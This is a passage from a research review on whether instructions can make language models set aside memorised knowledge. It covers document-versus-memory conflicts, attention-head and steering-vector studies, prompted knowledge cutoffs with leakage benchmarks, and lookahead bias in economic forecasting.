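Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence. A passage with a swapped name still contains clues to the original answer, such as the Washington Monument, and a freshly written one doesn't. The comparison by Xie and colleagues supports this, because the same models saw both kinds of passage. But the fresh passages were also more persuasive. One includes the claim that the French government's official website lists a place called Néma as the capital. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the models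 responded to the lack of contradictions or to the invented evidence. The T5 models' training probably explains part of the gap as well.

### When documents disagree or miss the point

A search usually returns several passages, which may disagree. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage that supported its memorised answer and one that contradicted it, its memorisation ratio rose from 8.9% to 65.4%. With two contradicting passages and one supporting passage, the ratio was still 50.3%. For questions about the most popular subjects, with one passage on each side, it reached about 80%.

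An instruction to answer from the documents can't determine which answer GPT-4 gives in such a case, since both answers are in the documents. GPT-4 could follow the instruction perfectly while its memory influenced which passage it relied on. The preference may instead have been for its own style, since GPT-4 had written the supporting passages, but that wouldn't easily explain why the preference was stronger for popular subjects. ChatGPT showed no such preference overall, with a ratio of 43%.

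Sometimes none of the passages answers the question. When given one irrelevant passage, ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72% of the time, an answer suggested by the passage 18% of the time, and its memorised answer 10% of the time. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, chose the answer suggested by the passage 92% of the time. ChatGPT may be less cautious in normal use, because the test listed "uncertain" as an option. The travel-expenses agent would have to say it was uncertain without being offered that option if the company's policy didn't mention dinner.

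### A lone document and a prior commitment

Jeripity Venkata tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three older models on 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works. Each "document" was a single false sentence, such as one that named the wrong director for a film. In the first condition, the prompt contained only this sentence and the question. In the second, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user then wrote that a new source contradicted it.

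The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer, in percent. The last two columns split the second condition's results by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Model | Document alone | After its own answer | After its own answer, least viewed third | After its own answer, most viewed third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
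| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

With nothing else in the conversation, four of the five models accepted almost any false sentence, even about famous subjects. Once they had given their own answer, all except Gemini followed the document clearly less often, especially on famous subjects. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies gave neither the document's answer nor its own, so its low figures don't mean that it usually kept to its original answer.

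A model's own words had more effect than a report of them. When the user stated in one message what the model had said before, GPT-5.5 still followed the document 98.2% of the time. But the second condition, unlike the first, also warned the model that the sources disagreed, which may explain some of the added resistance.

Part of the difference between famous and obscure subjects may come from whether the model could answer correctly without a document. The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without one, so many of the "memorised" answers were wrong guesses. In the version where the user reported the model's earlier answer, Llama followed the document on 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 57% of those it had got right.

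Jeripity Venkata treats these two conditions as separate "regimes". The quality of the document should matter most in the first, and how well the model has memorised the fact should matter most in the second. The paper acknowledges that its experiment doesn't test the claim about document quality, because every document was a short, confidently worded sentence. In the third regime, the model receives an instruction specifying which source to use.

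### "Only the document" and "your own knowledge"

For the third regime, Jeripity Venkata gave the same models 100 questions with a false document and one of two instructions. The first was to answer only from the document, without using prior knowledge. The second was to use their own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors.

With the first instruction, no model gave the memorised answer. With the second, the share of replies that followed the document fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude, 12% for Gemini, 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek. The difference between the two instructions was the largest effect in the study, but two details change what it means for a developer.

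The document-only instruction could make little difference for four of the models, because they already followed a lone document at least 96% of the time without it. The best evidence that it helped comes from Llama, which followed the document only 85% of the time without the instruction, and 72% of the time on famous subjects. (The 85% comes from the larger set of questions, so the comparison is approximate.) Most of the change in the other models came from the instruction to use their own knowledge, which is the opposite of what the travel-expenses agent needs.

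The percentages also leave out replies that gave neither the document's answer nor the memorised one. The paper's breakdown by fame implies that these made up about a third of Claude's replies and half of Gemini's under the own-knowledge instruction, so the models didn't always return to a memorised answer when they stopped following the document.

Obeying the own-knowledge instruction can be harder than these results suggest. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment from *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) in which a plausible conflicting text cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on tasks that called for the model's own knowledge. *Task Matters* found that such conflicts did a great deal of harm on tasks that depended on knowledge, but little on tasks that required hardly any. Repeating the document's content made models rely on it more, which helped or hurt depending on which source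 was right.

Jeripity Venkata put every instruction in a user message and used no system prompt. The results may not carry over to system prompts, because models can follow the same rule at different rates in a system message and a user message, as Mu and colleagues found with formatting rules. Jeripity Venkata also tested only one wording of each instruction per question.

### Heads that favour one answer

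In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) examined attention heads to see how a model chooses between its prompt and its memory. They gave Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. They made nearly 63,000 prompts by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals.

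Each head adds a list of numbers to the model's running total, and the model scores every possible next word by comparing the final total with that word's own list. This makes it possible to calculate how much a single head favours London over Warsaw:

contribution of head h = o_h · u_London − o_h · u_Warsaw

Here o_h is what the head adds, u is the list for each word, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and summing the results. A positive contribution favours the city in the prompt, and a negative one favours the memorised city. Yu and colleagues call heads with positive contributions "in-context heads" and those with negative contributions "memory heads".

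The researchers multiplied the value terms of one memory head out of 384 by −0.7, which reversed the head's contribution rather than just weakening it. In a sample where the model had originally given the memorised capital, this switched more than 80% of its answers to the city in the prompt. Across all the prompts, the share of answers using the city in the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and the share using the memorised capital fell from 43% to 4%.

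The opposite change, strengthening the memory head, was much less effective and raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. The head mostly promoted geographical words, and changing it did not produce the same switch on a broader collection of facts.

### Memory heads or anti-copying heads?

A head might favour the memorised answer just by making the model less likely to repeat words from the prompt, rather than by retrieving that answer. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, mainly by repeating experiments from Ortu and colleagues (2024).

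Those experiments used prompts that stated a falsehood, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then began the same sentence again. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completed it correctly in 412 of 10,000 cases. When Campregher and colleagues multiplied two attention heads' weights on the false word by ten, the number of correct completions rose to 5,274.

They then replaced each falsehood with the truth and strengthened the same heads. If these heads worked only against false statements, the model should have kept giving the correct answer. Instead, GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 70%, and so did that of the larger Pythia-6.9B. The heads seem to discourage the model from copying whatever the prompt says, whether or not it is true. (Researchers call this copy suppression, which is a different sense of "suppression" from the one defined at the start.)

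The original prompts had also made recall look better than it was, because some answers that seemed to come from memory were copied from another part of the sentence. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the correct answer was part of the subject's name. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the correct answer on 71% of those prompts and 23% of the rest.

This offers a different explanation for Yu's result. If a head suppresses copying, reversing it will make the model copy more, even if the model's memory of Warsaw is untouched. But Yu's head promoted geographical words, which fits better with recall, and Campregher and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment on Yu's model. They did find other heads whose effect depended on the subject. One head in Pythia-6.9B favoured the prompt's answer in questions about places and the memorised answer in questions about languages, so probably no single group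 of heads handles memory in general.

### A single setting for context or memory

An instruction about whether to use the document or memory has to work for any subject, so a more general control may exist. Minder, Du and colleagues looked for one in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024). They trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow two kinds of instruction, one to use only the context and the other to ignore it. The model passed a question only if it gave the document's answer under the first instruction and the memorised answer under the second.

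They found that the choice depended largely on one direction in the activations of layer 16, about halfway through the model. A direction is a pattern of numbers, and the activations can contain more or less of it. To set the amount by hand, they replaced the activations h with

h − (h · u)u + cu

where u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and c is the chosen amount. The first two terms remove whatever amount of the direction was there, and the last adds the new amount. A value of +6 made the model favour the document and −6 made it favour its memory.

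With the written instruction, the trained model passed 95% of the tests. When Minder and colleagues removed the instruction and set c by hand, it still passed 83%. The same direction also worked in the version of the model with no special training on this task, which passed 73% of the tests, considerably more than with the written instruction. It seems the model could already choose between the sources, but the written instruction didn't always set the control correctly. Consistent with this, models that did better on the task showed a larger difference in this direction between the two instructions. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

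The information about which source to use entered at layers 12 to 16, but the chosen answer appeared only around layer 24. Minder and colleagues suggest that later layers use this information to retrieve one answer or the other. If so, when the model answers from the document, it may never fully compute the memorised answer, although it could have done so if the information had selected memory instead.

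The method worked best when the model could copy its answer from the document. It did worse on arithmetic problems in which the context changed only one step. For example, if 5 equals 9 in the context and the problem is (5 + 1)/2, the model has to work out (9 + 1)/2 and answer 5. In practice, instructions to use a document often require this kind of reasoning. If a policy halves the dinner limit when a hotel includes breakfast, the model has to calculate the new limit instead of copying a number.

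### Copying is easier to induce than recall

In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) edited the activations of three small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, to shift them between relying on memory and relying on a document. For each model, they averaged the activations separately over passages relevant and irrelevant to a question, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations pushed the model towards memory, and subtracting it pushed the model towards the document.

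A multiple of 3 was enough to make the models copy, and it worked at several positions in the input. Bringing back a memorised answer required a multiple of about 30, applied at the document's false answer. This made the models' text less fluent, but it restored the memorised answer in up to 74% of cases where the models had almost never given it before.

The asymmetry agrees with Yu's finding that a memory head is easier to override than to strengthen. But Farahani and colleagues point out that their prompt told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there and otherwise to use their own knowledge. Interventions favouring memory therefore had to overcome this instruction, while the others were consistent with it. The difference might be smaller with a neutral prompt. It may also be smaller in larger models, since a plain sentence was enough to make GPT-5.5 disregard a document.

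Models can also ignore the document and answer from memory. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) caused this by replacing the correct answer in the document with something absurd, such as a hyphen. When the models ignored the document, an attention head still attended strongly to the place where the answer should have been. Increasing that kind of attention switched 92% of the answers to the document's version, which meant the models repeated nonsense.

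### Has the memorised answer gone?

These interventions show that a model can recover the losing answer, but not that this answer affects the reply when nobody intervenes. A model that gives the policy's figure of 35 euros every time may behave just as it would if it had never learned the figure of 50. If so, the memorised figure counts as suppressed for that question.

The standard test can't distinguish this from redirection, where the memorised fact still has some influence. If the document states the answer plainly, a model that never learned the fact would also copy it. Harder cases are more informative. GPT-4 favoured passages that agreed with its memory when documents conflicted, and ChatGPT rejected a passage that contained clues to the original answer. Models without the memorised facts would probably have behaved differently. Those two models are old and newer ones may do better,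 but the more recent test used only one short document at a time.

The evidence indicates that an instruction can change whether a model answers from a document or from its memory, and the change may be almost complete when one clear document covers the question. The model can still use the other source, and a second passage, an odd detail or a different instruction can make it do so.

### Agents that find their own documents

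In all these experiments, the researchers put the document in the model's context. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) contrasts conventional retrieval systems with agents that have a search tool. In a conventional system, the software selects passages and adds them to the context on every run. When an agent does the searching, a document enters the context only if the agent decides to read it. The travel-expenses agent might answer a question about dinner without searching, and so break its source instruction before any conflict between document and memory could arise.

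Even if the agent searches, the documents it retrieves can be out of date, incomplete or deliberately misleading, as *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) notes. The paper recommends measuring whether the documents support the agent's claims. This check would catch an answer of 50 euros when the figure in the policy is 35, but it would miss an agent that found two versions of the policy and chose the one closer to its memory, because that version would support the answer.

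The closest evidence from working agents is Xu and Wu's experiment with outdated instruction files. They added a sentence telling the agent which source to use, but both sources were in the project, so the experiment did not test whether an agent would use a document instead of its memory.

A direct test would put the source instruction in the system prompt and give the agent a search tool and a policy that departs from common practice. The policy would answer some questions clearly, contain conflicting passages on others, and not cover the rest. Running the same agent without the instruction would show how much the instruction changes the agent's answers and search frequency. None of the studies in this section ran such a test, and published examples are hard to find.

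Until someone tests this, a developer can at least keep the agent from skipping the search by having the program search the policy for every question and add the results to the context. The agent still decides what to make of the passages.

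## Can a prompt make a model answer as if it did not know later events?

A source instruction points the model to a document to use instead of its memory. A prompted cutoff, which tells the model to answer as if its knowledge ended on an earlier date, provides no such document. The model has to rely on its memory for everything before that date and disregard everything after it, but training stored both in the same weights.

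### Facts, word meanings and consequences

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao and colleagues tested cutoffs on three sets of questions. The 675 factual questions are about things that changed at a known time, such as who is president of the United States. The 303 semantic questions are about the meaning of a word, with a cutoff from before the word appeared or changed its meaning. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, a model should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock. The 689 counterfactual questions, which include the one about the Tokyo Olympics, are about something a later event affected, but don't mention that event. Another, with a cutoff in 2015, is whether EU citizens will still be able to work freely in the UK in 2021. The expected answer is yes, because the Brexit referendum wasn't held until 2016.

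Gao and colleagues wrote two system prompts that set a knowledge cutoff. P1 tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a certain year, and instructs it to assume it never learned anything later and to reply with only the answer. P2 lets the model think step by step internally but forbids it to reason about anything after the cutoff.

Across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the cutoff succeeded for an average of 82.5% of the factual questions, 70.0% of the semantic ones and 19.2% of the counterfactual ones. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, which were trained to reason at length before answering, did far better on the counterfactual questions. The table gives success rates in percent, first with P1 and then with P2.

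| Model | Factual | Semantic | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5 / 86.5 | 74.6 / 69.3 | 14.4 / 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6 / 76.4 | 57.8 / 57.1 | 15.2 / 12.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 89.9 / 88.7 | 56.8 / 61.7 | 47.8 / 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.1 / 84.6 | 66.7 / 66.7 | 72.3 / 70.1 |

DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, so reasoning training probably explains most of the difference between them. A model that answers immediately will tend to give 2021 for the Tokyo Games. If it reasons first, it can use the fact that the pandemic delayed the Games to work out when they would otherwise have been held.

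These scores are hard to interpret because success on the factual and counterfactual questions meant only that the answer changed. If a model lacks knowledge of a later event and gives the older answer even without a cutoff, correctly giving the same answer under the cutoff is scored as a failure. Gao and colleagues kept a question if at least one of three models other than GPT-4o could answer it, so the models they tested couldn't necessarily answer every question.

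The semantic score has a different problem. It compares numerical representations of the model's definition, o, and of the word's old and new meanings:

r(o) = cos(o, old) / [cos(o, old) + cos(o, new)]

Here cos measures how similar two representations are. The cutoff counts as successful if it raises r by any amount. A model could describe TikTok as a video app both with and without the cutoff and still pass because of a small change in wording. If the cutoff only varied the wording at random, about half the definitions would pass, so 70% is weaker evidence of success than it may seem.

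Some of the paper's questions also have wrong expected answers. One asks whether Greenland is part of the European Economic Community, with a cutoff of 1970. The expected answer is no with the cutoff and yes without it, but the correct answer without it is also no, because Greenland left in 1985.

### A stricter score

Asai and colleagues reused these questions in June 2026 with two changes. They dropped every factual and counterfactual question that any of their three models got wrong without a cutoff. On the counterfactual questions, they reported their hard score, which counts only right answers, as well as the soft score, which counts any change.

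Two further variants of P1 add a short task before the answer. In self-recall, the model first writes a sentence stating its cutoff, and in question-recall, it first writes one about relevant facts and their years. These variants were compared with two standard reasoning prompts. The table gives the hard score on counterfactual questions in percent.

| Added to the cutoff prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120b |
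|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.5 | 39.0 | 61.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 25.1 | 32.6 | 61.2 |
| Make a plan, then solve | 31.7 | 36.4 | 56.4 |
| Self-recall | 64.6 | 53.2 | 68.4 |
| Question-recall | 55.1 | 43.6 | 68.9 |
| Self-recall, then question-recall | 66.4 | 58.6 | 70.2 |

Self-recall is similar to the reminders that help in long conversations, except that the model writes the reminder itself. Self-recall doesn't always help. In one example, the model was asked what "flash mob" means with a cutoff of 2003, the year the term appeared. It wrote that its knowledge was limited to the time before 2003, but then gave the full modern definition, including social media.

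Asai and colleagues also built a benchmark from 900 wars, battles and other events, 100 from each century from the 13th to the 21st. Each question asks whether a named event has ever occurred, with cutoffs ranging from nine years before the event to the year of the event itself. Llama 3.3 70B answered 72.0% of questions correctly with P1 and 89.5% with both recall steps. With P1 alone, its accuracy was highest (74.9%) when the cutoff was nine years before the event and lowest (67.3%) when the cutoff was the year of the event.

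The correct answer is "no" under all of these cutoffs, so a model that denied every event, even those from long before the cutoff, would get a perfect score.

Even the hard score can give credit for an answer that relies on knowledge from after the cutoff. One question asks which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations, with a cutoff of 2010. Equatorial Guinea hosted it at short notice after Morocco asked for a delay because of Ebola, so the expected answer under the cutoff is Morocco. But African football's governing body didn't choose Morocco until January 2011. A model that confidently answers Morocco has ignored the effect of Ebola but still used another fact from after the cutoff.

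### Why the two studies disagree

With the same P1 prompt, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14.4% of counterfactual questions in Gao and colleagues' study and 56.7% in Asai and colleagues'. Filtering explains some of the difference, because it removed questions on which a model could fail by giving the older answer both times, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. If GPT-4o changed its answer on 56.7% of the questions it knew and on none of the others, it would have scored 14.4% overall only if it knew about a quarter of the answers. That seems too few for questions about major events.

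The number of options may also matter. Gao and colleagues describe two per question and Asai and colleagues describe four, which gives a model more ways to change its answer. On factual questions, the difference between the studies is reversed, with GPT-4o scoring 85.5% in the first and 64.7% in the second. Counterfactual questions were harder than factual ones in both studies, but by 71 points in the first and by 8 on the soft score in the second. The claim that cutoffs almost never work on counterfactual questions therefore rests on one version of the test.

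The studies' findings about reasoning also seem to conflict. Models trained to reason did much better in Gao and colleagues' study, while a prompt to think step by step halved GPT-4o's hard score in Asai and colleagues' study. The results for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained to reason, help to reconcile these findings. It had the highest score with P1 alone, and telling it to think step by step made almost no difference.

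For the other two models, step-by-step prompting did nearly all its harm on counterfactual questions. It raised GPT-4o's score on factual questions from 64.7% to 71.0%, and Llama's on historical events from 72.0% to 82.2%. When a question names the later event, writing down its date probably makes the conflict with the cutoff easier to see. When the later event matters only as a cause, reasoning can lead the model to the real outcome. In one example, a model with a cutoff of 2005 was asked when YouTube's Partner Program launched. It planned to find the launch year from what it knew before 2005, and then answered 2007.

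Reasoning training doesn't help everywhere. In forecasts made under a cutoff, Li and colleagues found that forbidden knowledge improved the predictions of reasoning models more than those of other models, even though their written reasoning referred to later events slightly less often. (They counted gpt-oss among the other models, which blurs the comparison.)

### When the right answer is "I don't know"

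In *ExAnte*, Liu and colleagues define a valid answer under a cutoff as one that satisfies

P(ŷ | t ≤ t_c, R_pre) = P(y* | t ≤ t_c, R_pre)

where t_c is the cutoff, R_pre is the set of relevant facts that people could verify by then, ŷ is the model's answer, and y* is the ideal answer based on those facts alone. This is close to the definition of suppression, but the standard of comparison is an ideal reasoner. A real model that never learned the later facts would also make mistakes about the earlier ones.

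Liu and colleagues distinguish leakage, where a model uses a memorised later fact despite the cutoff, from ex-ante reasoning, where it uses only earlier facts. A correct prediction may come from either, and good ex-ante reasoning can still lead to a wrong one.

To avoid that ambiguity, one of their four tests uses about 300 events that nobody could have predicted in detail. The model must give the exact date of an event that happened after its cutoff, such as the day in January 2012 when the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* ran aground. The prompt instructs the model to answer "I don't know" if necessary, which is the only valid answer. The table gives leakage rates in percent for cutoffs at three distances from the event.

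| Model | Prompt | 1 week before | 1 month before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | States the date | 67.3 | 34.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | Also bans later information | 38.0 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | States the date, then asks for a self-check | 34.1 | 22.3 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | States the date | 60.3 | 34.8 | 27.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Also bans later information | 26.7 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
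| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | States the date, then asks for a self-check | 2.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | States the date | 97.4 | 96.6 | 86.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Also bans later information | 97.7 | 94.4 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | States the date, then asks for a self-check | 20.0 | 7.1 | 3.8 |

The self-check is a prompt for the model to check whether its answer relied on later information and, if so, to revise it. It worked less well on longer answers. In another test, models had to list notable computer science papers published in the same year as the cutoff but before it. Without the self-check, between 33% and 42% of the papers they listed came out after the cutoff. Liu and colleagues put the natural baseline at 50%, so the cutoff had only a modest effect. With a cutoff of July 2018, one list included the paper on the language model BERT, which came out that October, and the self-check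 found no leakage.

In a third test, models wrote short facts about a Wikipedia topic, and 10% to 23% of the results leaked. Sometimes a model found a problem and made it worse. Under a cutoff at the end of 2011, one claim said that Facebook had gone public in May 2012. The revised claim still gave the year and added that the offering had raised 16 billion dollars. (The remaining test uses share prices.)

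*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the date questions in May 2026. The table again gives leakage rates in percent.

| Model | 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6 | 13.1 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 41.8 | 40.5 |

At 30 days, GPT-5.4 leaked much less than GPT-4o did when the prompt only stated the date, and slightly less than GPT-4o did with an explicit ban. Ding and colleagues used a mixture of wordings, so the improvement is hard to measure. On Wikipedia topics, the three newer models leaked at rates of 13% to 17%, about the same as their predecessors.

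The wording and position of the cutoff also mattered. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" led to less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although both set the same limit. A cutoff placed before the question worked better than one placed after it, which favours putting it in the system prompt. Ding and colleagues interpret this sensitivity as a sign that models respond to the phrasing without checking each fact against the date.

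### Does obeying a cutoff use the forbidden fact?

A cutoff gives a date, not a list of forbidden facts. To apply it, a model has to decide which facts fall on which side. In Ding and colleagues' notation, a fact f is admissible if

τ(f) ≤ t_c

where τ(f) is the time at which the fact became verifiable. The prompt supplies t_c, but the model can get τ(f) only from memory. To recognise that it shouldn't know about the *Costa Concordia* accident, it apparently has to remember when the accident happened. The fact would then influence the answer even when the answer is "I don't know", and the prompt would have redirected the model's knowledge without suppressing it.

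Judging whether something could have happened by a certain time does seem to require this kind of recall. In one task from *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), a model must judge whether a US president could have used a certain invention in office. To do this, it has to recall the president's term and when the invention became available, then compare them.

One of Liu and colleagues' prompts includes a worked example in which the reasoning is that a stadium riot in Egypt happened on 1 February 2012, that this is after the assumed date of 28 January, and that the model therefore can't know about it. Someone who didn't know the date couldn't make that comparison. Asai and colleagues print an answer that follows the same pattern. Asked whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender, with a cutoff of 2021, the model wrote that the legislature had passed the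 law on 9 June 2021. It then stated that its knowledge ended in 2020 and answered no, which counts as a success on the test.

Suppression depends only on the output, so a model could recall an event's date internally and still respond exactly as an ignorant model would. The leakage rates suggest that models usually don't manage this. A model that had never learned of an unforeseeable accident would be just as ignorant of it with a cutoff one day before as with a cutoff one month before. But GPT-5.4 gave the date 50% of the time with the one-day cutoff and 7% of the time with the one-month cutoff. How often it said that it didn't know therefore depended on how close the cutoff was to the accident, and it could only have got the accident's date from memory.

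Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a self-check is an exception. It leaked at a rate of 3% to 4% at every distance, which is close to what we would expect from a model without knowledge of later events. But the self-check may have made the model decline almost any question about a date, and the test cannot rule this out because it has no questions about earlier events.

A model can also obey some cutoffs by recalling the fact that fits the stated year, without having to suppress the later one. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, found attention heads in three small models that connect a year in the prompt with a subject. Given the words "In 2004, the president of South Korea was", these heads help the model choose the right name for that year. When Park and colleagues switched off two of them in Llama 2 7B, the probability of correct answers about dated facts fell from 29.7%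 to 25.6%, and the model more often named a president from another year. For facts that don't change over time, the probability fell only from 61.8% to 61.7%.

If a cutoff works in a similar way, a model asked to name the president as of 2022 could retrieve the 2022 answer without ever using the next president's name. Park and colleagues didn't test cutoff prompts, and the modest drop suggests that other parts of the model also handle dates. Still, the argument for redirection is weaker for questions that had a different answer before the cutoff than for new events, which have no earlier answer to retrieve.

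### Training a model to check dates

Some researchers accept that a model will keep using its memory of dates and train it to use that memory more reliably. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write critiques of answers that pointed out any claims from after the cutoff, then trained small models to produce similar critiques. This reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average leakage on date questions from 76.8% to 0.8%, while training on correct answers alone reduced it only to 35.5%. But every cutoff in that test comes before the event, so a model that always declined to answer would have 0% leakage.

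Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, argue that forgetting is the wrong goal, because the same fact is legitimate evidence for one cutoff and a violation for another. They train a model to list dated evidence before it makes a prediction. The model writes several answers to each question, and if any of them contains a claim from after the cutoff, each answer receives the reward

exp(−0.5 n)

where n is its number of late claims. An answer with no late claims gets 1 and an answer with one gets 0.61. Training rewards accurate predictions only when all the answers are free of late claims. Across three kinds of prediction, leakage fell from between 2% and 13% to between 0.6% and 3.7%. This measure covers only the claims that the model lists as evidence, so a memorised outcome could still affect the prediction without appearing among them.

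### What would an ignorant model say?

How a model with no information about later events would answer depends on the question. If its training data ended in 2020, it would probably answer that El Salvador hadn't adopted Bitcoin, because no country had. Asked for the date of the *Costa Concordia* accident, a model whose data ended before then might have information about the ship but not the accident. If the data ended in 2004, a model asked about YouTube's Partner Program would have no information about YouTube, which didn't exist yet. The dataset's expected answer is that the program never launched, and one model matched it by writing that YouTube had not introduced such a program as of 2004. That reply passes the test but shows that the model still has information about YouTube.

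Invented events would make a better comparison. A researcher could ask for the date of a real accident after the cutoff and for the date of an equally plausible accident that never happened. For a model that had never learned of the real accident, the difference

p_θ("I don't know" | s, x_real) − p_θ("I don't know" | s, x_invented)

should be close to zero, since both accidents would be equally unfamiliar. None of these cutoff benchmarks includes such pairs.

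*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) used a similar design for facts in the context window. In one scene, a character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. A twin scene changes only the object and the place. The score is the share of replies that mention their own scene's fact minus the share that mention the twin scene's fact, so lucky guesses cancel out.

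Eleven open models scored an average of 67 points for speech in a foreign language and 72 for speech that the character couldn't hear (lower is better), although most could correctly state what the character had perceived. In October 2026, the strongest closed models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored at most 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 points on foreign speech with little reasoning and 3 with a lot. This success was partly fragile, since changing the layout and description of the scene raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0 to 21.

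These results show that some current models can speak almost as if they didn't know a fact. But in role-play the scene description specifies which speech the character can't hear or understand, while a model given a cutoff date has to work out from memory which facts came later. The most reliable fix in role-play was to remove the hidden fact from the prompt, and a developer can't do that with facts in the weights.

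The equivalent for a cutoff is to train a model only on text from before that date. *TimeCapsule* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that modern models asked to speak as Victorians produce "costume drama", which imitates the period's style but keeps present-day assumptions. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, compared such models with modern ones on 866 questions about the English-speaking world from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a date and a point of view, such as that of an American fashion writer in the 1870s.

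One test measures whether a model gives a higher probability to an authentic answer from the period than to wrong or anachronistic ones. On fill-in-the-blank questions, Talkie 1930, which was trained only on historical text, did so 39.5% of the time. A version of Talkie trained on web text did so 18.2% of the time, and the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B did so 10.8% of the time. Stating the period in the prompt therefore didn't make the modern models' probabilities match those of Talkie 1930. Part of the difference probably comes from familiarity with old prose rather than from knowledge of later events. When the models wrote their own answers, commercial models did better than the historical ones.

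## Does forbidden knowledge still shape forecasts?

The Tokyo Olympics example showed that a memorised outcome can shift a model's forecast without appearing in its explanation. Even a small shift invalidates a test on past data.

Economists usually test forecasting models by replaying history. They fit a model to data up to 2004, forecast 2005, add the 2005 data, forecast 2006, and so on. A language model keeps the same weights throughout, and those weights may already reflect every outcome. The resulting error in the score is called lookahead bias.

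The bias also affects tasks that don't look like forecasting. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of classifying the tone of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might call it optimistic, while one that has read about the 2008 crash might call it negative, because its weights contain later information that the article doesn't. Extracting names or reported figures from old documents mostly avoids this bias, but listing the risks in an old earnings call does not, because the model has learned which risks came true.

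### Remembered figures and a pretended cutoff

Lopez-Lira and colleagues first measured how much economic data GPT-4o had memorised by giving it the name of a series and a date and asking for the value. The model's training data end in October 2023. For 1990 to September 2023, its US unemployment figures were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points. Its closing levels for the S&P 500 share index were off by 0.6%, with the right day-to-day direction 81% of the time. For dates after the training data end, the average error was 17% and the direction was right 46% of the time.

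Recall was less consistent for individual companies. The average error on month-end share prices was 11% for the largest fifth of companies and 25% for the smallest.

They then asked GPT-4o to predict US economic growth for each quarter and told it not to use information from after 2010. The table shows the percentage of its predictions that were right about whether growth exceeded 2.5%, depending on where they put the instruction.

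| Location of the cutoff | Right, 1990–2010 | Right, 2011–2023 | Quarters without an answer, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 97.6 | 98.0 | 1 |
| User message only | 98.8 | 66.7 | 32 |
| Both | 97.6 | 69.2 | 38 |

With the cutoff only in the system prompt, GPT-4o's predictions were as accurate for the forbidden years as for the permitted ones. It was right only 40% of the time for the few quarters after its real training data end, so forecasting skill can't explain its 98% accuracy on earlier quarters. A cutoff in the user message had an effect, mostly by making the model decline to answer. With the cutoff in both places, accuracy was 69%, but this figure is based on only 13 quarters.

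Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that even a cutoff that seems to work would leave a researcher no wiser. In the notation used earlier, with θₜ for the weights that the same training would have produced from information available by time t, a researcher wants a prompt s such that

p_θ(y | s, x) = p_θₜ(y | x)

but can observe only the left side. An accurate forecast may come from recall, as Liu and colleagues also note, and an inaccurate one may come from a model that uses what it knows to imitate a forecaster of the period. They prove that, without further assumptions, the outputs reveal nothing about the right side.

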